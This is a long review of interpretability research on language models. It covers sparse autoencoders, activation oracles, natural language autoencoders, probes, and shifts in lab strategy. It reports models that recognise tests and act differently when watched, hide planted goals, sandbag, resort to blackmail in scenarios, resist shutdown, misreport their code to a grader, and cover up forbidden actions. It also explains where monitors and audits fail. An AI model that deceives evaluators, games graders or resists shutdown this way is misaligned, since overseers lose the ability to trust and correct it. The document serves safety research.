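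Researchers averaged a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on it. In one example, a model had said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, but the most active feature of the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were worse for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten, with a success rate of 74%, compared with 95% for the ordinary features.

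Discovery is harder to score than detection because nobody knows how many surprises an SAE should have found. The evidence that SAEs help with discovery is mostly individual successes, chosen by people who were using the tool. That is enough to justify keeping SAEs available, but not to show that they find more than a careful person with simpler tools would.

### Cammarata's case that networks are already readable

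In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had adopted SAEs because it wrongly blamed superposition for the confusing neurons that researchers found in early networks. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, also writes that people can read most neurons in modern models directly, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

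Good evidence supported the belief that neurons were unreadable. In 2023 researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread described a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The same year, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations accounted for more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

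Cammarata's first evidence comes from image networks. Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 was easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron represented cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the small networks should have packed unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

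Cammarata also withdraws a famous example of his own. *Zoom In* showed a car feature spreading into neurons for dogs, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network was storing the feature there for later use. He now says that nothing later in the network retrieves it and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activity, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes much of the apparent confusion to how neurons grow during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone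 who saw only the end result might think these jobs were unrelated.

Follow-up work has supported parts of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron promoted the word "John" both in the context of who wrote the last of the four Gospels and in the context of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron's effect is easy to state. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

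The 90% figure is the weakest part of the case. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what qualifies as one job, and says it should be treated only as a rough guide. Ignoring weak activity makes neurons look tidier, but the model may still be using that activity. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each word in one model, its loss rose by 2.9%. On the illustrative curve used earlier for SAEs (with the exponent of −0.05), that increase corresponds to training with only a little over half the compute.

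Even if individual neurons are readable, there may also be too many for an auditor to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports the idea that larger models are sparser. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each one had a clear label, an auditor would have to understand how they all worked together.

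Another objection is that Cammarata could be right about neurons without having shown that SAEs were unnecessary in the residual stream, the shared running total that a language model's neurons read from and add their results to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with him about neurons but still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need to save space. AxBench and the studies by Heap and by Jørgensen and Hansen all used SAEs on the residual stream. The additional curve detectors in InceptionV1 also fit poorly with his account, because they were in the early layers and he attributes the network's untidiness mainly to problems in the later ones.

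Given Brown and Michael's work on failed promises, we would expect an essay like this, in which the advocate of a new direction blames the old one's disappointments on a technical error that the new one avoids. Unusually, much of the error Cammarata describes was his own, and readers can check his account against *Zoom In*. Neurons still have to pass the kind of test that SAEs often failed, and early results are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

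## What interpretability has contributed to safety work at AI companies

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually did worse than simpler methods on benchmarks, but even a mediocre detector can change what a company concludes about a model. For example, it might show that a model did well on a safety test only because it recognised the test. Most published cases come from Anthropic, which builds the tools, trains the models and writes the reports. It often doesn't report what simpler methods would have found.

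### The auditing game of 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, from March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a goal that other researchers had trained into a model. This was probably the blue-team exercise that Amodei described the following month. The model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, first learned from invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the automated graders that companies use in training. Some of these biases were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, but others were not, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

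Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden goal using a mixture of SAEs, data searches and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

This doesn't show how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams could also search the invented documents that had taught the model about the biases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that in later automated audits, AI agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may have served mainly as a way to search the training data.

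The UK AI Security Institute published results from a similar game in December 2025, about models that deliberately underperform on tests. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. The blue team tried behavioural tests, internal methods such as probes, and further training, but couldn't reliably tell the underperforming models from the honest ones. The most useful remedy in the game was training on a single correct answer, which didn't require interpretability. It restored the hidden abilities, though it sometimes improved the honest models too.

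### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025 is the clearest case of interpretability changing a safety judgement. The model's measured misalignment rate was 0% in scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, but it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a test. When researchers reran the scenarios using a steering vector to reduce the model's awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

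Behavioural tests alone would have left the figure at 0%. The model's written reasoning gave reason to doubt it, but couldn't show what the model would do if it didn't suspect it was being tested. The closest alternative would have been to make the scenarios more realistic, which takes more work and fails if the model still recognises them as tests.

The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because such scenarios are extreme by design. Steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the concept, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of random vectors of the same size. Still, the case shows that a perfect score can depend on the model recognising the test. Researchers found this with one of the field's simplest tools, without having to explain how the model works.

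Choosing what to steer is harder when several features look alike. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model generally identified a blackmail scenario as a test and refused to take part. Amplifying one feature made the model blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. That feature was connected to later features about acting on desperation, and the others to features about discussing it. An investigator who relied on the labels could easily have monitored the wrong feature.

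The researchers then asked an AI judge to rank 10 groups of similar features by which would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the judge scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature and 0.381 when it also saw the later features. The extra information helped, but the judge was still often wrong.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by giving inexpensive extra training to copies of the models they studied. To use one, a researcher writes a question that includes placeholder symbols, such as "? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At those symbols, the program rescales the studied model's activity to the same overall size as the oracle's own and adds the two together.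 If h is the oracle's activity at a placeholder and v is the studied model's activity, the result is h + |h| × v/|v|, where the bars denote length.

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. It used only a model's activity to answer questions about the model's hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after a passage. The researchers then applied it to altered copies of the model that were not in its training data. In one test, 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

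Simpler methods did better than that comparison suggests. Investigators could also have the model complete a message beginning "The secret is...". Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle matched or beat the best method of this kind on two of three secret-keeping tasks and lost on the third. They also found that ordinary prompting worked well for detecting when a model was making things up.

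An oracle's training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty, so it answers fluently whether or not the activity contains the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one of their oracles invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The order of the options in a question may matter too. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, then asked again with the options swapped, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

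Even a correct answer may not come from the model's hidden thinking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the model's internal activity and then answer from that text. If a user has written "this is only a test", an oracle that reports that the model suspects a test may add nothing that a reader couldn't already see. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts. The study trained some of its oracles on models with a secret word.

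### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activity without being asked a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns the activity into a short English text, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. The method resembles an SAE, but uses English sentences instead of a list of features.

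The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of its squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activity. If those errors are 3 and 10, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

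An explanation can get a high score without being true. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an unfinished couplet about a carrot, one explanation quoted a line about "Wearing my white jacket" that wasn't in the prompt. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were also more likely to be right. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they had no comparable way to check claims about the model's thinking.

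The researchers therefore use NLAs mainly to find hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. Someone reading through the training data could have found these examples without an NLA, but would have had little reason to look for them.

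In another case, the tool made a possible lie look less deliberate. Researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the word where it gave the result. A separate analysis of the model's circuits supported the claim that it had calculated the answer beforehand.

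In one case during training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a programming shortcut) despite an instruction not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Anyone comparing the code with the instruction could have caught this. The NLA's explanations added evidence of motive by describing the line as a way to mislead a grader.

### Measuring suspicion that a model doesn't state

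The most widely quoted NLA results concern evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share for training. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never said it suspected a test.

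These percentages depend on how the researchers count. They sampled 50 words from each response and marked the whole response as aware if any of the 50 explanations mentioned a test. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware even if the model was never aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-word rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only for comparisons. The measure moved in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from awareness, and it mostly fell when they made the tests more realistic. On the blackmail test, however, it found less awareness than the model had openly stated.

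They also reran the auditing game with AI agents investigating a model that had dozens of odd habits. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the hidden goal 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools, including SAEs. This is an advance because finding the goal had previously depended on having the data, but the agents still failed most of the time. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, including the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they had the data from every stage, they searched mainly in the later ones, and the NLA raised their success rate. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but favoured their tool.

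Other researchers have reached mixed conclusions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs recovered the secret word from most models trained to hide one. They were worse than the best methods at detecting models with broader misalignment, but better than a method that could only observe behaviour. The tests in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) include identifying a writer's native language from an essay in English. As a sensible control, the researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 different ways, since an NLA could otherwise get credit for revealing information the model would have given if asked.

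### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, describes the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's internal activity into a list of words the model is disposed to say, now or later. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in activity at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the same word and all later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts to get a grid of numbers, J. The read-out is softmax(W × norm(Jh)), where h is the activity, norm rescales the result, W gives each word a score and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

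The two-neuron network from the first section gives a rough illustration of the lens, without the rescaling. Suppose that each extra unit of activity in the first neuron raises the score for "Texas" by 0.8 and lowers the scores for "capital" and "California" by 0.4 each. Suppose also that each extra unit in the second neuron lowers "capital" by 0.7, raises "California" by 0.7 and leaves "Texas" unchanged. At (0.5, −0.87), the activity for "Texas and capital", the scores are 0.40 for "Texas", 0.41 for "capital" and −0.81 for "California". The lens would list "Texas" and "capital" even if the model was about to output "Austin".

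During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model hadn't written. When the researchers removed the activity behind these words, the model showed some malicious behaviour it hadn't shown before. This supports the lesson of the Sonnet 4.5 case but has the same weakness, since removing part of a model's activity may affect more than its suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers also used the lens to develop a method of training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it.

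Anthropic invited outside commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Nanda, one of the commentators, replicated some of the findings on an open model. The lens still misses concepts that don't correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey traced some of its errors to positions in the text that add noise to the average. Their improved version sorts the activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor results.

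A newer tool can have only a small advantage over the logit lens, an older and simpler tool that reads an intermediate layer as though it were the last one. In a test on Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used a newer tool to find 25 prompts on which the model seemed to hold back something it represented. The logit lens found 21 of them and no others. If the two tools were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same tool one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the newer one is better.

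### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's latest system card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness seemed to affect something the model did. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

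cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card hardly says how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is a serious omission. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts when it isn't thinking about tests and never when it is. With awareness in 43% of transcripts, the audit would report a rate of about 1.1%. If the model became suspicious in exactly those cases where it would otherwise misbehave, the audit would report zero. Anthropic's approach to Sonnet 4.5, which was to reduce the awareness and measure again, is the obvious way to find out.

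The evaluation awareness figures are relevant to the company's overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its view that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely with four claims. One is that the company's alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

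The main published change in that judgement in 2026 came from incidents in which Anthropic's models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Citing these incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk remained low for the newer model, but wrote that such assessments were ultimately "a function of vibes". No published interpretability result has yet changed one of these ratings by itself.

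### Investigating incidents

By late 2026, Anthropic's researchers were also using interpretability to investigate real misbehaviour by AI models. Lindsey writes that Claude and other models had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team has contributed to several investigations, including one into an incident during cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Alignment* page also lists an October 9 report on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use.

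Logs usually show what a model did, and its written reasoning may suggest why. When that reasoning is missing or doubtful, interpretability can help, for instance by indicating whether a model that attacked a real system represented it as real or as part of a simulation. The two cases need different training.

The evidence is harder to assess than in an auditing game, where someone planted the cause and can confirm the answer. Investigators also know before they start that something went wrong, so they may see wrongdoing in ambiguous explanations. They could guard against this by mixing in transcripts of similar tasks that went well and not telling whoever interprets the tools' output which are which.

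In a better-controlled example from June 2025, OpenAI researchers studied why training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. Using an SAE on GPT-4o, they found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in the misaligned models. Amplifying the feature caused misbehaviour, and suppressing it made misbehaviour less common. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to repair the model without an SAE, but the feature gave a plausible explanation of the problem and a possible early warning of it.

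### Probes in deployed products

Probes have had the clearest practical success. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect attempts to misuse it. Its researchers had tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. Earlier designs worked on short prompts but failed on very long ones, so the team developed new designs and trained them on more varied examples. Combining probes with a language model that read the conversation gave the best results for the cost.

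The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation, because they use activity that the model has already computed. A separate language model has to process the conversation again. Suppose the separate model uses 100 units of computation per conversation and a probe uses one. If the probe checks every conversation and passes 3% to the separate model, the average is 1 + 0.03 × 100 = 4 units. If the probe flags 95% of dangerous requests and the separate model recognises 90% of those, together they catch about 86%, compared with 90% for the separate model alone. The company catches slightly fewer dangerous requests but uses 25 times less computation, and it can use some of the savings for a better second check.

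Anthropic reported a similar system the same month. It combined linear probes with separate classifiers, used about one-fortieth as much computation as its baseline, and refused only 0.05% of requests in real traffic.

Both systems mainly look for dangerous requests from users. Developers can collect many examples of such requests, but they have few confirmed examples of a model secretly pursuing its own aims. The probes therefore fulfil a promise to monitor deployed AI, but not the more ambitious promise to detect a deceptive model. NLAs might help detect deception, but they generate hundreds of words for each activation they process, and Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

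### Scorecard

"Delivered" here means that companies use a method for the stated purpose and have shown an advantage over a simpler one. The verdicts are based on what companies and outside researchers had published by early December 2026.

| Promised use | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor deployed products for misuse | Delivered | Probes check conversations in Gemini at much lower cost than a separate language model |
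| Find dangerous flaws before release | Partly delivered | Tools have supplied useful clues, but nobody has measured how many real flaws they miss, as Amodei's 2027 goal would require |
| Reveal what a model doesn't state | Partly delivered | NLAs have picked up signs of unstated evaluation awareness, but researchers can't observe what a model really believes to check them |
| Trace misbehaviour to its cause | Partly delivered | The Russian replies led to faulty training data, but explanations of real incidents are hard to confirm |
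| Design training through better understanding | Partly delivered | The Jacobian lens inspired a method that improved behaviour in experiments |
| Detect deceptive models reliably | Not delivered | Agents with an NLA found a planted goal only 12–15% of the time without the training data |
| Monitor deployed models for their own hidden aims | Not delivered | Lindsey lists this among his team's current research, and NLAs cost too much to run on everything |
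| Show that a model is safe | Not delivered | No tool has a known miss rate on real models, so a clean result proves little |

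## How Google DeepMind and Anthropic scaled back their goals

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams both gave up full reverse engineering as their main goal. On December 1, 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that the Google DeepMind team had turned from "complete reverse-engineering" to whatever would best help AGI go well. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, but that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. Neither goal had a deadline, so dropping it broke no commitment.

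| | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old goal | Reverse-engineer networks completely | Understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts |
| New goal | Solve problems that matter for AGI going well and that suit interpretability researchers' skills | Catch misbehaviour that models don't put into words, find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and study how models think and generalise |
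| Stated reasons | Disappointing progress, and models that are now much more worth studying | Safety work needs interpretability now, models' written reasoning may become less informative, and real incidents need explaining |
| Time horizon | About 10 years, with extra weight on the next 2 to 5 | Immediately or within 6 to 18 months |
| Measure of success | Results on proxy tasks | Likely effect on safety work |

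The timelines refer to slightly different things. Nanda and colleagues want their work to produce results within roughly ten years, and they value the next two to five years most because AGI might arrive by then. Lindsey's 6 to 18 months is when Anthropic's team expects much of its research to affect safety work. Counted from the announcement, that period ends in June 2028, so it includes Amodei's 2027 deadline, but helping with safety work is a far easier standard than reliably detecting most problems. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lindsey's post, Anthropic considers methods that read a model's internal activity too unreliable to be the main defence, though they can already help find problems that other methods miss.

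Both teams describe a shift in emphasis. Lindsey's team still does basic science, and Nanda and colleagues call reverse engineering "one bet among several" and want the field to keep making it. They also say that their ultimate aim hasn't changed. They had always hoped that understanding networks would make AGI safer, but in practice they had pursued understanding for its own sake. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were just giving up, and explained that they were giving up on complete reverse engineering but felt great about their actual goal. In Joly's terms, they dropped the specific promise of complete reverse engineering but kept the generic promise of making AGI safer.

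### Disappointment or better uses

A team can drop a goal because the work has gone badly or because something better has turned up, and you can't tell which from the decision alone. Suppose full reverse engineering is worth 100 units and has a 10% chance of success, so its expected value is 10, while practical work is worth 6. The team should switch to practical work if the chance of success falls to 5%, or if it stays at 10% but practical work becomes worth 12.

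Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind give both reasons. Their disappointment comes from several obstacles that still put near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach. SAEs leave large errors, which show no sign of going away. Networks also have backup routes, so disabling a component may not reveal what it normally does. And models now produce long chains of reasoning, choose words partly at random and call outside tools, which makes their behaviour much more complicated than a single next-word prediction.

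Researchers also had new opportunities, because models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only theorised about, such as evaluation awareness and cheating on tasks. Researchers had also become better at building model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular flaw so that others can study it. Nanda and colleagues now think the strongest argument for their new approach is that it seems to be working.

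The dates suggest that disappointment came before the new opportunities. Nanda said in a talk around the time of the announcement that the team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs and that he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. The poor results on practical tasks followed. In July 2025 he recorded the interview that Wiblin introduced by warning that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda's view had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, the announcement's main example of what had become possible, came only that autumn, though there had been earlier signs of opportunity, including the auditing game in March.

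Lindsey first argues that Anthropic needed to change because the team increasingly has to explain misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute had warned in May that models' written reasoning could become harder to monitor, according to its *Technical primer* (2026).

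But the greater need for interpretability can't fully explain the change. If interpretability has become more urgent, that is a reason to do more of it, but it favours practical work over full reverse engineering only if full understanding won't come soon enough. Lindsey's argument therefore depends on a fairly pessimistic judgement about the old goal, whatever the team feels about its progress. Sina reports that researchers came to see full reverse engineering as extremely hard and perhaps impossible in the near term, but its article mixes summary with commentary and doesn't make clear whether this explanation is Lindsey's or its own.

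Ordinary learning explains most of Google DeepMind's change of course. The team got poor results, published them and changed direction within the year. Nanda and colleagues blame much of their slow progress with SAEs on having measured reconstruction instead of usefulness, which is the mistake the new approach is meant to prevent. That explanation also fits Brown and Michael's work on how people retell failures, but it may well be right, and the team's earlier reliance on reconstruction is documented. Unlike typical advocates of a new direction, they also discuss how it could mislead them. They deny that they changed course to prove their worth to Google, and point out that researchers outside the AI companies had argued for much the same approach.

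### Proxy tasks and the simplest method

Nanda and colleagues want every project to connect a distant goal to something researchers can measure now. They start with a way research could help AGI go well, such as helping to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers. From this they choose a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. Nobody can test that yet, so each project also needs a proxy task on today's models, such as the auditing game of March 2025.

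Success on a good proxy task should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the North Star. Researchers can also add restrictions to make a task more like the future problem. For example, people may not be able to judge the outputs of a superhuman system, so a task might require researchers to investigate today's models without seeing their outputs.

The task can test understanding as well as usefulness. In one project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was made from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, especially where the reasoning model backtracked with a word like "Wait". If the researchers supplied that word, the base model could continue reasonably well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this,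 they generated the text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. At those points, they applied a steering vector. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Venhoff and Arcuschin chose that test after they had found something interesting. Nanda and colleagues accept this, but recommend that researchers limit open-ended exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and then look for a task that could show whether they have learned anything. If they can't find one, they should usually move on.

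Lindsey was less keen on such discipline. He told Nanda and colleagues in 2025 that he found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two, until the researchers found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent its usual helpful character. That finding then led to a practical question, which was whether holding the direction at a high value would make the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda and colleagues think that this freedom suits Lindsey's team because it has good research taste and is often the first to look inside a new model, but that most researchers lack those advantages.

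They also recommend "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first and developing complicated ones only if those fail. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even after being told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Nanda said in the interview that he had thought it might be real, while his manager had always found it boring.

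The team read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. They answered the question without examining the model's internals. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

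Google DeepMind and Anthropic both announced support for practical work, but for partly opposite reasons. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team often started by reading a model's reasoning, and Nanda and colleagues were impressed by how much they could learn without studying the model's internals. Anthropic changed direction in 2026 partly because that reasoning was becoming less reliable. Lindsey expects it to become harder to learn about models without studying their internals, and wants better tools for reading the internals directly. His view is compatible with method minimalism, under which researchers should turn to complicated tools once simple ones fail. But tools take years to develop, so a team that waits for the simple method to fail may not have a replacement ready.

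### When the proxy misleads

The main danger of proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people try to improve their score on it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model thinks something as explicit as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test full of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically.

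Suppose that 90% of the lies in a test are explicit and 10% are strategic, while in a future system only 20% are explicit. A team has two detectors to choose from:

| | Explicit lies caught | Strategic lies caught | Overall, in the test | Overall, in the future system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 5% | 86% | 23% |
| Detector B | 80% | 50% | 77% | 56% |

The team would choose A, which is much worse where it matters. More testing of the same kind would only make the team more confident in the wrong detector. To discover the problem, someone has to ask how future lies might differ from those in the test, and then build a test that includes those different lies.

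Even the showcase for pragmatic interpretability, the work on Sonnet 4.5, could have gone wrong like this. According to Nanda and colleagues, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. If Lindsey's team had scored vectors only by how well they suppressed such mentions, it couldn't have chosen between them. Choosing the vector that produced the most blackmail would have been worse, because that could have favoured vectors that cause misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team had to explore further to find out what each vector was doing.

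This is a good argument against relying on a single number, but not against proxy tasks in general. SAE researchers had no proxy tasks and still relied on a single number, reconstruction error. Nanda and colleagues' remedy is for researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy and replace it when it no longer tracks the North Star, which requires them to be willing to drop a test they are doing well on.

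Practical standards could also leave interpretability researchers with methods that take extra effort but explain very little. Methods that use a model's internals have to compete with prompting and other methods that don't require that effort. If only the winners continue, researchers will keep the methods that scored well, which may not be the ones that explained much. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) might fail both as explanations and as practical tools. Nobody can trace which part of a model's activity led to a particular description, so an NLA doesn't reveal a mechanism, and it makes things up, so it is a doubtful monitor.

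The NLA example is too harsh, because Anthropic's researchers used an NLA to find faulty training data behind the unexpected Russian replies. A practical standard can also leave room for understanding, as the backtracking experiment shows. But teams do face pressure to favor scores, because managers and funders can compare them more easily than insights into how a model works. A team that reports both may be judged only on its score.

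### The case for staying ambitious

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, thought ambitious interpretability was far from dead.

Gao mainly argues that understanding should stay useful longer than a trick that happens to work. AGI will probably look very different from current models, so a safety method has to keep working as models change. Researchers who know why a method works can better judge when it will fail. Relying on a method without knowing why it works is like fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. Gao also compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers inspect everything a program is doing and can quickly expose wrong assumptions that they might never have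 thought to test one at a time.

Nanda and colleagues agree that future models will differ, but doubt that anyone can tell in advance which discoveries will carry over. They note that much of what interpretability researchers already do transfers poorly. There is some evidence for both views. Google DeepMind's early misuse probes failed on very long prompts, which is the kind of brittleness Gao warns about, but the team fixed them without fully understanding the model. Developers can make such repairs when they can see the failure. Gao's argument is strongest for a model that hides its failures, because such repairs would help much less there.

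Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress toward full understanding. To test a feature's label, such as "Texas", they can replace the feature's real activity with what the label predicts and run the model. If performance doesn't suffer, the label captured what mattered. To test a circuit, they can set everything outside the circuit to its average activity and see whether the model can still do the task.

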